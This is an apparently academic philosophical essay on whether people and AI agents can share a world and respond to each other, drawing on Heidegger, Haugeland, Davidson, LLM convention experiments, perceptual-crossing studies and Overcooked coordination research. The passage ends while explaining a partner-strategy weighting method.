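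Pointing is a better example for the conventionalist, since children learn it and people do it differently in different places. In some communities they point with their lips. If the lecturer had pointed at the lectern and waved the visitor away, the visitor's understanding would have depended in large part on a learned and fairly general practice.

General practices, however, also don't single out particular objects. "Make way for someone carrying something" applies to doors, chairs and staircases as well as to lecterns. The visitor singles out this lectern because the lecturer is heading for it. The conventionalist can say that the practice and the lecturer's movements together determine what the visitor does, and that is probably true. But then the visitor's conduct depends on what the lecturer is doing with the lectern, as the responsiveness condition requires.

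Knudsen's objection therefore defeats Okrent's version, on which being with others depends on proper behaviour within one community. It doesn't defeat a conventionalist who explains being with others by very general practices together with the other person's behaviour. That conventionalist disagrees with Knudsen mainly about whether someone could respond to another person without having learned any practice. Infants would be the obvious test case, although by the time they can reach for things they have been among people for months and may already have learned some practices.

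### Conventions among language models

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* in *Science Advances*. They put language-model agents into groups of between 24 and 200. In each round the program paired two agents at random and asked each to choose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list. The agents earned points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't, and each then saw what the other had chosen. An agent had access only to a short record of its own recent rounds, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

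The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Two agents choosing at random from a list of ten names would match one time in ten, but in a group that has settled, nearly every pair matches. The researchers found this with four models, three from Meta's Llama family and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though newer systems have since overtaken them all. Groups could also favour some names even when single agents, tested without any history, showed no preference. When the researchers added agents that always gave a different name, a large enough minority could change the whole group's choice.

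This resembles the Oberlin case in that many names would have worked, nobody was in charge, and each pair's success made the next one more likely. It is less clear that the agents had a convention by Lewis's strict definition. They conformed, and there were alternatives, but whether they had expectations or preferences depends on what one thinks a language model is. They could hardly have had common knowledge about a population that nobody had told them about.

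In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg disputed that the conventions had emerged. They presented evidence that the models recognised the coordination game from their training data, and argued that the agents were reproducing an outcome they had already seen. Ashery and colleagues replied that such contamination is a concern but doesn't rule out group dynamics that emerge from the interaction, and pointed to differences between models. Both sides may be partly right. A model could have learned from its training data to repeat whatever worked last time, which would explain why a group agrees on a letter but not why it agrees on that particular one.

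The critics' explanation would not trouble Dreyfus. If the models picked up a way of playing from an enormous record of what people do, that is at least a little like learning a public skill by imitation. But he would find purpose missing, because the agents pursued points because the instructions mentioned them, and it is doubtful that anything was at stake for them.

An older result shows how little a group needs in order to agree on a name. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), Baronchelli, Luc Steels and colleagues studied a game between simple programs. One program sends another a word from its list. If the second program already has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the second program adds it to its list. When random pairs repeat this exchange, the whole population ends up with one word. These programs would not count as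 sharing a world in Knudsen's sense, because they have only lists of words.

So a group can arrive at a common label without sharing a world, and language models arriving at one is not evidence for or against their sharing a world. The task scored only whether two names matched, so it made no difference what a name stood for, or whether it stood for anything. If two agents used the letter K for a paragraph, one could rewrite the paragraph and see whether the other still looked for it under K. That test wasn't possible in the naming game, which had no such object to change. The experiment doesn't refute conventionalism either, because one agreed letter is very far from the web of tools, tasks and roles that Dreyfus and Koo have in mind.

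### When the two accounts disagree

The two accounts lead to the same conclusion about most pairs of colleagues, because people who know the norms of their work usually also notice what the others are doing. To tell the accounts apart, we need partners who know the norms but don't notice what the others are doing, or the reverse.

Suppose the writer of the grant proposal tries out two assistants, either of which could be a person or an AI agent. The first knows all the conventions of proposal writing but ignores what she does. She moves the budget to the front because this funder reads it first, and the assistant moves it back because budgets usually come last. She cuts a paragraph on risks, and the assistant writes a new one because proposals normally have one. Any single edit would look reasonable to an experienced grant writer.

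By Okrent's standard, this assistant behaves properly, so it and the writer share a world. On Knudsen's account, the assistant doesn't share the proposal with her, because nothing she does to the budget changes how the assistant treats it. She may share the proposal with the assistant in one direction, because she keeps adjusting to its edits. This holds only if she assumes the assistant can intend the budget.

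The second assistant has never seen a grant proposal. It writes the budget as a story and opens with two paragraphs of thanks. When she turns the story into a table, it writes the next costs as rows for the table. When she crosses out the thanks, it asks whether she wants them at the end. A conventionalist should say that she and the assistant don't share much yet, and will share more as it learns how people write proposals. On Knudsen's account, they can share the proposal from the first edit if the same-entities condition also holds. The assistant's question is some evidence that the condition holds, because in asking it, the assistant treats the thanks as something she could put elsewhere. The new rows are weaker evidence, because a program that copies the format of the last edit would also have produced them.

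The conventionalist will object that the first assistant did lack the right habits, because paying attention to a colleague's changes is itself part of editing a document. In most offices, it is. To distinguish the two accounts, the writer should therefore do something that no convention covers. She might write the word "onion" beside passages that she wants left alone. If a partner edits two such passages, sees her restore them and then leaves the third untouched, it has responded to her, since it had no convention about "onion" to follow.

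A conventionalist could still appeal to a general practice of picking up other people's odd habits. But that practice is the same thing as the responsiveness condition, so the two accounts would no longer disagree about the case. Within a week "onion" may well be a convention between the two people, with each using it because the other does. People form such private labels in repeated reference games, in which one partner describes the same pictures to another over several rounds. But the responding came before the convention and gave rise to it.

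The same example bears on another complaint Knudsen discusses, from the philosopher Irene McMullin. She worries that if public norms are all we share, other people become interchangeable representatives of those norms. Koo can answer that roles are only where we start with people, and that we get to know some of them much better. Putting a different writer in charge of the proposal would test how far an assistant has got beyond that starting point. The first assistant would carry on exactly as before, while the second would leave the onion passages alone until the new writer, unaware of the arrangement, asked why nobody was fixing them.

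## Can an AI system intend anything at all?

An assistant that leaves the "onion" passages alone has responded to the writer, but a critic can still ask whether it intends those passages at all. To intend something is to direct oneself at it, and perhaps an AI system directs itself at nothing. It may only turn strings of characters into other strings, while the people using it deal with paragraphs, budgets and deadlines. If so, anyone who tacitly assumes that an agent can intend her budget is wrong, even if the agent does the work well.

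### The stone, the dog and the human being

In his 1929/30 lectures, Heidegger held that a stone is worldless, an animal is "poor in world", and human beings are "world-forming". A stone on a path touches the ground, but the ground isn't anything to it. A dog finds its way around the furniture, though Heidegger doubted that it deals with a table *as* a table. A person can eat at the table, stand on it to change a bulb, or sell it. *Animality Revisited* links the dog's case to the German word *Benehmen*, the "behaviour" of animals, and the person's to *Verhalten*, the conduct in which people encounter things as such.

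Heidegger's comparison left out machines. In *Do AIs Have Dasein?*, Resto Quiñones puts them with the stone. He takes from the French theorist René Girard the idea that being with others requires imitating them. In the Gospel story of Peter's denial, for example, Peter joins some strangers at a fire by behaving as they do. Resto Quiñones adds that a person can imitate how others deal with a thing only if it can show up for him and he can conduct himself towards it, so the fire has to show up for Peter too. He argues that nothing can show up for an AI system in this way, and that trying to reveal an object to one would be "like trying to surprise a rock".

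Resto Quiñones's argument depends mostly on that last claim, which he asserts more than he argues for. His main support is that an AI system's actions lack the kind of meaning that human actions have, which is close to the conclusion he wants. The rock is also a bad comparison, because crossing out an agent's paragraph changes what it writes next, while a rock doesn't respond to anything it is shown. This doesn't prove that the agent intends the paragraph, since a chess program also reacts to its opponent's moves, but it does mean that someone has to examine the agent before classing it with rocks. He also doubts that even a conscious AI could respond to a request with irony. Language models already produce ironic replies, so he would have to say that the irony isn't really theirs, which is the point in dispute.

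Heidegger was more cautious about his own comparison. He admitted that it was circular, because he needed some idea of what life is before he could use the comparison to find out. He also said that an animal can't tell us about itself, so we have to interpret its sounds and movements.

### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland offered a separate reason for doubt. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies Haugeland's 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" to large language models. On Lemelin's reading, only a being that "gives a damn" can understand anything, and giving a damn includes both the care through which a world opens up for someone and the capacity to take responsibility.

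Suppose the total in a grant proposal doesn't match the figures above it. The writer is embarrassed because she has told her colleagues that the money will be enough, and she stays up until she finds the mistake. An agent told to check the sums may find it sooner, but if it misses the mistake and the funder rejects the proposal, it doesn't have colleagues to face as she does.

Haugeland's claim concerns the sort of being that understands, so it is compatible with people understanding many things they don't care about. An accountant can correct a total while thinking about lunch, but she does care about keeping her job, and the total matters to her because of how it connects with the rest of her life.

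Lemelin distinguishes two views of what a machine would lack. On an *additive* view, understanding is added to abilities such as recognising and inferring, which a machine could have without it. On a *transformative* view, understanding changes what those abilities are, so a machine without it doesn't recognise a budget in the sense that the writer does. Lemelin uses Haugeland's "existential holism" to criticise additive theories. If Lemelin is right, we can't say that an agent fully intends the budget and just doesn't care about it.

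The dog is a problem for the strongest version of this claim. It doesn't take responsibility for getting anything right, but it cares a great deal about its dinner, and it would be strange to deny that it is directed at the dinner. Lemelin can answer that he is writing about understanding, which requires more than intending does. Intending would then require only that things can go well or badly for the being itself. The dog meets that requirement, but there is little reason to think that an AI agent does, since its goals come from instructions and training.

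Is even the weaker requirement necessary? The best argument for it is that if nothing matters to the agent, nothing makes it *wrong for the agent* to move one paragraph rather than another. One could reply that the writer's purposes determine which move is wrong. But a follower of Haugeland can then say that the directedness also belongs to the writer, just as a map is about a town only because people use it to get there.

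Haugeland's view may not apply to every possible machine. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) accepts much of his diagnosis but suggests that "with enough time, we might make computers give a damn". It proposes making models heed limits of time and mortality and respond better to a complex world. This proposal is speculative, and it leaves open how to tell a machine that cares from one that has learned to behave as if it did.

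### Patterns in what people write

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that we can explain what language models do without crediting them with understanding. They make no claim about what machines could never do. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a question from a survey on the Covid pandemic about whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer would have passed as a participant's, although nobody had had the experiences it described.

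According to Durt and colleagues, words have meaning through their use in people's lives, and this use leaves patterns in what people write. A model captures the "statistical contours" of that use and can rearrange the patterns into new text, which they compare to making a collage. Human readers then fill in the missing context.

Durt and colleagues also disagree with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language with something outside it. Durt and colleagues think this divides form from meaning too sharply. They ask how a computer could then recombine mere form into text that is both new and relevant. Their answer is that text already carries part of the meaning, though it is incomplete and distorted.

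The GPT-3 example is good evidence that fluent text about an experience doesn't show that anybody had it. This removes a reason to say that models intend things, but it isn't a reason to say that they can't. A child also picks up patterns from what adults say, and we don't take that to show that she means nothing by her words. The survey question was also an easy case for their view, because GPT-3 had no pandemic experience to get right or wrong. An agent editing a proposal can get the file wrong, for example by adding a sentence that would suit most proposals but contradicts the third page of this one.

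### Borrowed words

If the patterns come from people who were writing about budgets, the model's word "budget" may be about budgets too. This reply relies on *semantic externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam gives the example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech but still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she relies on others in her community who can tell them apart.

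Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs can have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have the right ones. They mean the intentions behind the use of words, which is a narrower sense of intending than being directed at a thing. They also reject the externalist suggestion that deference to other speakers is enough to give the outputs meaning.

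Much depends on what deference involves. The person who says "elm" will usually accept correction from a forester, so her reliance on others shows in what she does. An agent can accept correction too. If the writer tells it that "budget" here covers only the equipment, it can use the word that way from then on. An externalist will count this as deference, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that it is deference only if the agent intends to use the word as the writer does, and the example is consistent with both views.

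Whether a system's words refer is a separate question from whether the system is directed at anything, though an argument about intentions may bear on both. Even if the externalist is right that the agent's words refer, that would not show that the agent intends anything. The names in a telephone directory refer to people through the community that uses them, but the directory doesn't intend anybody. An agent whose words don't refer might still intend something, as a dog can try to get a ball without having any words.

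### One world or two?

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of technology, proposed in 2024 that a language model produces real language but doesn't refer to the world outside it. Instead, it organises its material into a connected whole, "not the world as such but a world". She observes that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian *mare*, but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. If she is right, an agent might intend something, but never the budget that the writer intends, so the same-entities condition would fail.

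Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, answers with an argument that Davidson first used against the idea that different cultures live in different worlds. It goes roughly as follows:

1. If a speaker's language organised a wholly separate world, we couldn't translate it into ours.
2. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to think it was a language.
3. We can identify particular mistakes and mistranslations only against a large background of agreement.
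4. We do understand most of what language models produce, and we do identify their mistakes.
5. So their sentences are, by and large, about the same world as ours.

Only the fourth step is new, and it is persuasive. When the writer complains that the agent has given the wrong deadline, she takes its sentence to be about *her* deadline. If the sentence were about something in a world inside the model, it might have been correct there. Denson also answers the point about the sea, suggesting that a model trained on enough poetry and memoirs might connect the word with such summers as well as most English or Italian speakers can.

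Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. Denson doesn't think that a model holds anything true, so he uses the beliefs of the people who wrote the training data instead. Training breaks the connection between any one writer's belief and any one sentence the model produces, but the writers' beliefs still shape the output as a whole. This substitution can explain why the model's sentences are about our world, but it also changes Davidson's argument from one about interpreting a speaker to one about interpreting a text.

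Denson acknowledges this limit. He sees no reason to say that the computer itself uses language, and he writes that "humans and machines are not on equal footing". He claims that generative AI intervenes in the one world there is. This is literally true of an agent that moves paragraphs, but it is also true of a flood that ruins the only printed copy of a document. "World" here is also closer to the sum of all things than to Heidegger's web of uses and purposes.

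In a 2025 reply, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi still maintains that models construct "a representational world within". She bases this on a reading of Kant that treats structures as activities rather than fixed arrangements. Her view is more plausible for a chatbot with access only to the conversation than for an agent that reads a file, changes it and reads it again. If the agent deletes the wrong row, it gets a different table the next time it reads the file. The writer sees the change too, so they now have the kind of common cause that Davidson's triangulation requires. Both still need to respond to the table *as* a table with a row missing, and Davidson's argument about translation can't show that the agent does.

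### What happens inside the model

To find out whether an AI system can intend anything, one has to look at the system itself. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of which internal states and processes in a neural network produce a given output. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the field's findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate linguistic patterns, but only in combination with a theory of what understanding is.

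Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual, factual and principled understanding. In the proposal example, an agent might have something like conceptual understanding if the same internal state became active for "budget", "costs" and a table of prices. It might have factual understanding if it connected this budget with this project and its deadline, and principled understanding if it added up the figures by a general method instead of recalling similar sums. Beckmann and Queloz also stress a large difference from human thought, which they call "parallel mechanisms": a model may reach a familiar result in a very unfamiliar way.

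To intend something in the world, a system needs an internal state that does more than correlate with it. The width of a tree ring correlates with the year's rainfall, but the tree doesn't intend the weather. The state should at least guide what the system does, and it should be possible for the state to be wrong. Researchers can test whether a state guides the system by altering it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. If they altered the state that seemed to stand for the budget's position and the agent then looked for the budget on the wrong page, that would be good evidence that the agent uses that state.

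Davidson's question about the child and the dog applies here too, because the state might track the budget or only a particular string of characters. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the budget as a table, translating it into Danish and moving it to another file. Only a state that tracks the budget should survive these changes. The agent should also be able to treat the budget as too long for the page, too small for the project, or evidence that the applicant can plan.

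On the weaker reading of "significance", an agent that passed these tests would be directed at the budget, because it could take the budget in several ways and connect it with other things. Its actions would be directed at the budget even if it had no experiences. On the stronger reading, which requires something to be at stake for the agent, the tests would show very little. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces disputes about what models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and that seems right here. More discoveries about internal states could persuade Durt and colleagues that the explanation involves more than patterns in text, but they wouldn't show Haugeland's followers that anything is at stake for the system.

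### The dog under the table

In *Interpersonal Understanding*, Knudsen (2022) compares our understanding of animals with our understanding of other people and finds that sharing between people and animals is one-way. This is a case of *asymmetric sharing*, in which one party can take up the other's dealings with things but not the reverse.

Heidegger uses a domestic dog as an example in his lectures, in a passage that Aphelis reproduces in English. The dog belongs to the house, though not in the way the roof does. It lies under the table, runs up the stairs with us and eats when we eat. Heidegger calls this "being-with" but not "existing-with", because in his view a dog "does not exist but merely lives".

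People can *go along with* an animal, which means following what it is doing with the things around it. As Schrijvers recounts, we know at once to run from a snake but not from a caged gorilla, because we take the bars as an obstacle *for the gorilla*. Knudsen holds that animals can't do this with us, because an animal experiences things only as "correlates of its drives and capabilities", whereas in a human world more and more things can take on more and more uses. A dog's owner understands that the lead means a walk to the dog, but the dog doesn't understand that the owner might also lend the lead to a neighbour or claim it as a business expense.

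Heidegger asks what it is about the animal that invites us to go along with it while also "refusing" us the possibility. So he wasn't confident that people can fully enter into the dog's dealings either, and the neat one-way arrangement owes a lot to Knudsen. *A Dog Does Not Exist but Merely Lives* (2017) criticises the whole discussion for starting from a human-centred assumption. The way dogs play with people may also raise doubts. A dog that drops a ball at someone's feet and waits seems to treat it as something the person can pick up and throw, so it may share some objects with people even if it can't share all of them.

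Denson suggests that "poor in world" may be unfair to birds but "just right for machines". However, AI and the dog are poor in different ways. The dog can take a table as only a few things, but some of them matter to it very much. A language model can describe a table as a desk, a stage, an earthquake shelter or a disputed heirloom, but as far as anyone can tell none of these matters to it. The model appears to come closer to people than the dog does if having a world depends on how many ways one can take a thing, but the dog is far ahead if it depends on whether anything matters. Heidegger could put stones, animals and people on a single scale because both features increase together from one to the next, a pattern that AI doesn't follow.

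It is also less clear which side can follow what the other is doing. People understand a hungry dog partly because they get hungry too. The writer can follow many of an agent's edits because the model learned from human writing, but if it arrives at them in unfamiliar ways, she may be bad at predicting where it will go wrong. She also can't keep up with an agent that compares ten thousand old proposals in an hour. The agent, however, can pick up her half-finished table and continue it. If the agent intends anything, then in some tasks it may be able to follow and continue her work better than she can follow and continue its work.

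*Constituting What Counts*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a different asymmetry. It starts from the claim that people and AI systems each build their own picture of which entities a scene contains, and that these pictures don't automatically agree. In its proposed interface, people settle the *endurants*, things that persist through time such as a paragraph or a patient, while machines infer the *perdurants*, events that unfold over time such as a revision or an illness. The paper divides the work this way because people are accountable for the result, not because machines are incapable. An office might sensibly adopt this division even if its AI agents could intend everything its staff can. The dog's case is different because it lacks the ability to take up a tax return, whatever the rules are.

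### Three questions

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow if we separate three questions about an agent and some entity *x*, such as the budget:

- Does the AI system intend x?
- Does the human tacitly assume that it can?
- Does the AI system's behaviour embody an assumption that the human can intend x?

The answers can differ. One person may assume too much, like the woman who put down her box because of a voice in a radio play. Another may assume too little, and treat the agent as an elaborate spell-checker when it is keeping track of her argument. The chess program's calculations include an assumption about its opponent whether or not the program intends the bishop move.

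The answers Knudsen's definition requires depend on the kind of sharing. The table shows what the same-entities condition requires in each case, assuming the responsiveness condition also holds.

| | AI intends x | Human assumes AI can intend x | AI assumes human can intend x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares x with AI | Not required | Required | Not required |
| AI shares x with human | Required | Not required | Required |
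| Sharing is symmetric | Required | Required | Required |

The first row is the same kind of case as the radio play. A person can meet the definition with respect to an agent even if the worldlessness objection is right and no AI system intends anything. Under the stricter wording in Knudsen's introduction, the first "Not required" in that row becomes "Required", and the objection rules out sharing in either direction.

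The word "assumes" in the last column makes it stronger than the question about behaviour, because an agent that intends nothing can't assume that the writer intends the same budget *as it does*. Behaviour that looks like such an assumption is therefore evidence about this column only if the answer in the first column is yes. Suppose an agent leaves a note asking the writer to check a figure. It has acted as a person would who took the figure to be there for the writer. Someone who thinks the agent intends the figure can count the note as a sign of sharing, while a follower of Haugeland will see only the outward form of sharing. They can still agree about whether the agent leaves such notes, and whether it stops when the writer has no access to the file.

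### Living together

Kwon (2025), in *Is AI a subject that can live together with humans?*, sets three conditions for two subjects to live together, as opposed to merely being in the same place or depending on each other in an ecosystem. Each must be conscious of its relationship with the other, the relationship must be reciprocal, and both must have the same representation of it. He concludes that humans and AI can be together but can't live together.

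These conditions are more demanding than Knudsen's, which strangers on a bus can meet without thinking about their relationship. They also require a common representation of the relationship itself, not of the things the parties deal with. A lodger may regard his landlady as a friend while she regards him as a source of income. By this standard they don't live together, but by Knudsen's conditions they share a kitchen and can disagree about who owns the things in it.

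Kwon bases his negative answer on the claim that humans are "ontically different" from AI, meaning different in the kind of thing they are. He thinks it very unlikely that AI could build the same world as ours, and says that people and AI can never enter each other's worlds. He holds this even for a conscious AI. But if the difference in kind is enough to rule out a shared world, the argument hardly needs the three conditions. Dogs also differ from us in kind, and we would still want to know which differences prevent which sorts of sharing.

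His demand for reciprocity is the closest of the three to the responsiveness condition and the easiest to investigate. The writer can change how she treats the budget and see how the agent responds, and someone else can change what the agent does and see how she responds.

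## Does each side's conduct respond to the other?

Almost any program that takes input responds to people in some way, so we need to know what kind of response an agent gives, not just whether its output changes when the writer does something.

Suppose the writer types "shorter, please" and the agent returns a shorter paragraph. This is *reaction*, in which what one party does next depends on what the other has just produced. After a week of such requests, the agent writes short paragraphs for her from the start, though it still writes long ones for her colleague. This is *adaptation*, in which a party's behaviour changes with its history with a particular partner. Then she copies the budget's total into the summary on page one, and from then on the agent corrects the summary whenever it changes a cost. Because she copied the total, the agent now treats it as a number that other passages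 rely on, rather than only as the last line of a table. This is *uptake*, in which one party treats a third thing differently because of what the other does with it.

The responsiveness condition concerns how A treats a third thing, x, and what B does with x, so only uptake meets it. A reaction needn't involve any third thing, as when B sneezes and A jumps. Adaptation can be entirely about the partner, as when someone speaks up for a person hard of hearing. Knudsen asks for more than uptake, which even the chess program shows.

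Telling uptake from adaptation requires at least two parts of the work that the person treats differently. Suppose the writer checks every figure in the budget by hand and leaves the timetable as the agent wrote it. If the agent becomes more careful with both, it may only have adapted to a careful person. If it becomes more careful with the budget alone, that looks more like uptake, though perhaps agents are always more careful with money. To test for that, a fresh copy of the agent should work with her while she checks the timetable and ignores the budget. The numbers below are invented.

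| | Agent's checks on budget | Agent's checks on timetable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer attends to budget | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Writer attends to timetable | 6 | 5 | 1 |

General carefulness raises both numbers in each row equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. A standing preference for budgets adds the same amount to both differences. Subtracting one difference from the other removes both effects and leaves 4, the part that depends on which thing she attended to.

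Responsiveness also has a direction. It is *AI to human* when the AI's conduct responds to the person's, and *human to AI* when the person's conduct responds to the AI's. Symmetric sharing requires both.

Each side can respond to the other without a common goal. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, use "coordination" for cases in which a person and a machine pursue separate objectives but each takes the other's activity into account. They use "collaboration" for cases in which the two have a common goal, but people have anticipated and programmed everything the machine might do. A collaborator of that kind might only ever react, while two rivals could take each other's activity into account a great deal. Calling an agent a teammate therefore tells us little about whether it takes the other side's activity into account.

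### Two people on a line

The clearest experiment on how two sides respond to each other did not involve AI. *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) reports the experiment, and *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes it in detail. Ten pairs of blindfolded people took part, with partners in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move a small marker left and right along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the marker passed over something, pins pressed against a finger of the person's free hand, and the touch felt the same whatever the marker had met.

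Each participant could meet the partner's marker, an object that stayed still, or a lure that copied all the partner's movements from 50 pixels away. Both people felt it when their markers met, but only the person who met a lure felt that contact, because the partner's marker was 50 pixels away. The participants had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner.

| Source of the touch | Share of touches | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to touches |
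|---|---|---|---|
| Live partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Moving copy | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Participants could tell moving things from fixed ones, but nothing here suggests that they could tell a live partner from a copy. Two thirds of their clicks followed meetings with the partner, but they also met the partner more often than the copy. For each touch they received, they clicked on the copy at least as readily as on the partner, as the last column shows. If we leave out the fixed object, 52 of every 67 touches came from the partner, so someone who clicked equally often on anything that moved would have got 78% of those clicks right. The participants got 74% right (66 out of 89).

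They succeeded because of how they moved. People who felt a touch tended to turn back to check what it was. When two live markers crossed, both people turned back, so they kept crossing and stayed together. When someone crossed the copy, only that person turned back, because the partner had felt nothing and carried on, taking the copy along. Meetings with the copy were therefore rarer. Lenay and Stewart call the back-and-forth between live partners an *attractor*, a state that the pair tends to stay in once they reach it.

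Turning back at a touch is only a reaction, but it was enough for the pair to succeed at a task neither person could do alone. Good joint performance is therefore weak evidence of uptake, or even of adaptation.

Researchers still disagree about what the result shows about social understanding, as Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2016) explain in *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*. Interactionists say that the interaction solved the task, since neither individual recognised the other. Individualists reply that each click was one person's judgement, and that people made the same judgement about the copy, when no interaction was taking place. The individualists seem right that the clicks were individual judgements, but the interactionists seem right that the interaction explains why most of them were correct. This dispute doesn't affect the responsiveness condition, which requires only that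 each side's conduct respond to the other, whether or not anybody can tell that it does.

People can also learn to tell their partner from the copy, as participants did in a 2014 version of the experiment recounted by Deschamps and colleagues. In that version, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami told the pairs to cooperate and allowed each person one click per trial. When both members of a pair clicked correctly, they often did so within a short time of each other, and these trials tended to involve more turn-taking. That makes sense, because a copy moves when its owner moves and can't wait while someone else takes a turn.

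### What a recording takes away

The copy can be generalised to a *replayed-partner control*, in which a participant faces a recording of a partner's behaviour instead of the live partner. The recording has the partner's speed, skill and habits, but it doesn't respond to what the participant is doing now.

Lenay and Stewart used a recording in a follow-up with twenty people. Each kind of object now had its own sound, such as a car horn or a bicycle bell, and the participants had to work out which sound belonged to which object. In the last two of four sessions, the moving lure replayed movements that the partner had made earlier. By the final session, 85% of participants picked the right sound for their partner. They had practised by then, and the sounds helped them keep track of each object, so this doesn't show that they could have done it by touch alone. It does suggest that people can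 learn to recognise a live partner from how the encounters go. (The direction here is human to human.)

Suppose the writer works with a live agent and then with a recording of it, and the work goes worse with the recording. The recording lacks the live agent's responses to her, so the worse result is evidence that the agent was responding to her. It doesn't show that she was responding to the agent in any special way, because she may have treated the agent and the recording alike, just as the people on the line turned back for both partner and copy.

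To test whether people respond to an agent's conduct, researchers should keep using recordings of the agent but vary their content. In one recording, the agent repeatedly returns to the budget, and in another, to the timetable. If people who see the first recording then treat the budget differently from people who see the second, the agent's recorded conduct caused the difference, because the people could not have influenced it. Researchers can also test the reverse by playing a recording of a person to an agent. This is often easier because software can restart from exactly the same state and face the same recording with a single change.

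However, recordings become outdated, which is a serious weakness. Nothing that people did on the line changed the line, but if the writer deletes a row from the budget, a recorded agent may still try to edit it. Her partner then seems broken, and the work suffers for that reason, whether or not the live agent used to respond to her. Short recordings reduce this problem, as do tasks in which nobody moves or changes anything.

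The comparison can be unfair in other ways. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) compared live control by a human with recorded human speech and movement presented as computer-controlled. The live performance varied between participants, so it differed from the recording in content as well as responsiveness. The paper acknowledges this but points out that adjusting to each participant is part of live control. Participants may also have behaved differently with the recording because they thought they were dealing with a computer. A better control would be to record live sessions with one group, play the recordings to another, and describe the partner to both groups in the same words.

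### Adding a shared object

Two markers on a line can meet only each other, the copy and the fixed object. There is no third thing that both people can deal with, so uptake is impossible. Deschamps and colleagues added a shared object. Their twelve pairs explored a line with three fixed objects: one that both people could feel, and one for each person that only they could feel. Each person thus came across two objects of the same size and had to find out, without talking, which one their partner could feel too. After a minute of exploring, they had fifteen seconds to click on the shared object.

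Participants clicked on the shared object more often than anywhere else. This held in all three versions of the equipment, including one in which the partner and the objects felt identical. They also spent more time around the shared object and met each other there more often. People linger at objects they can feel, and the shared object is the only one both can feel, so they keep meeting there.

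This comes closer to uptake than anything on the original line, because whether A takes an object to be shared depends on what B does near it. The participants' mistakes are even stronger evidence. In the two versions where partner and objects felt alike, participants clicked in roughly 9 to 10% of trials on a place that was empty for them but held a private object for their partner. They could have encountered only their partner there, yet they treated the place as an object because their partner did.

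The researchers told participants that one of the objects was shared, so the experiment can't show that people would have assumed this on their own. Clicking is also a limited way of treating an object, since nobody used it for anything. The experiment didn't include a recorded partner, so we don't know how much the result depended on the partner being live. A recording of somebody lingering in the right place might have led to many of the same clicks. This result, too, comes from interaction between humans.

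### Cooks who had practised with themselves

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners in human-AI teams uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put onions into pots, wait for the soup to cook, fetch dishes and deliver the soup for shared points. Two competent cooks can still do badly if they block each other or each wait for the other to fetch a dish.

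Researchers often trained agents for such games by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This had worked extremely well for competitive games such as Go. In the kitchen game, however, Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that agents trained with a model of human behaviour did better alongside people than self-play agents did, as Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*.

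*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure similar to that of the assistant that kept moving the budget back. In a ring-shaped kitchen, some agents trained by self-play learned to carry onions clockwise and others anticlockwise. Either direction works well if both cooks follow it, much like the rule in Oberlin about who rings back. But an agent that has only met copies of itself has never needed to find out which way its partner is going, so when it meets a person coming the other way, the two may block each other.

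### Working with unfamiliar partners

Much of the later work gives agents a wide variety of partners in training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that also tries to identify its partner's strategy during the game. The researchers collected games between many simulated cooks and sorted the cooks' behaviour into *K* types. In a new game, the agent gives each type *c* a weight *w*<sub>c</sub>, starting with equal weights. Each type predicts what the partner will do next. Once the partner has acted, the agent adjusts the weights:

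- Update: multiply each *w*<sub>c</sub> by (*p*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>η</sup>, where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that type *c* gave to the partner's actual action and η sets the speed of learning. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
- Share: replace each *w*<sub>c</sub> by (1 − α)*w*<sub>c</sub> + α/*K*, where α is a small number.

The agent then plays the way it learned to play with the type that has the largest weight. If η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. The sharing step keeps any type's weight from becoming too small, in case the partner changes strategy. Suppose one type cooks and the other serves. Each action that fits one type has a probability of 0.8 under that type and 0.2 under the other. The partner cooks for twenty actions and then starts serving. Without sharing, the cooking type's weight is by then 4<sup>20</sup> times the serving type's, and the serving type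 needs 21 actions to overtake it. With α at 0.02, it needs only three.

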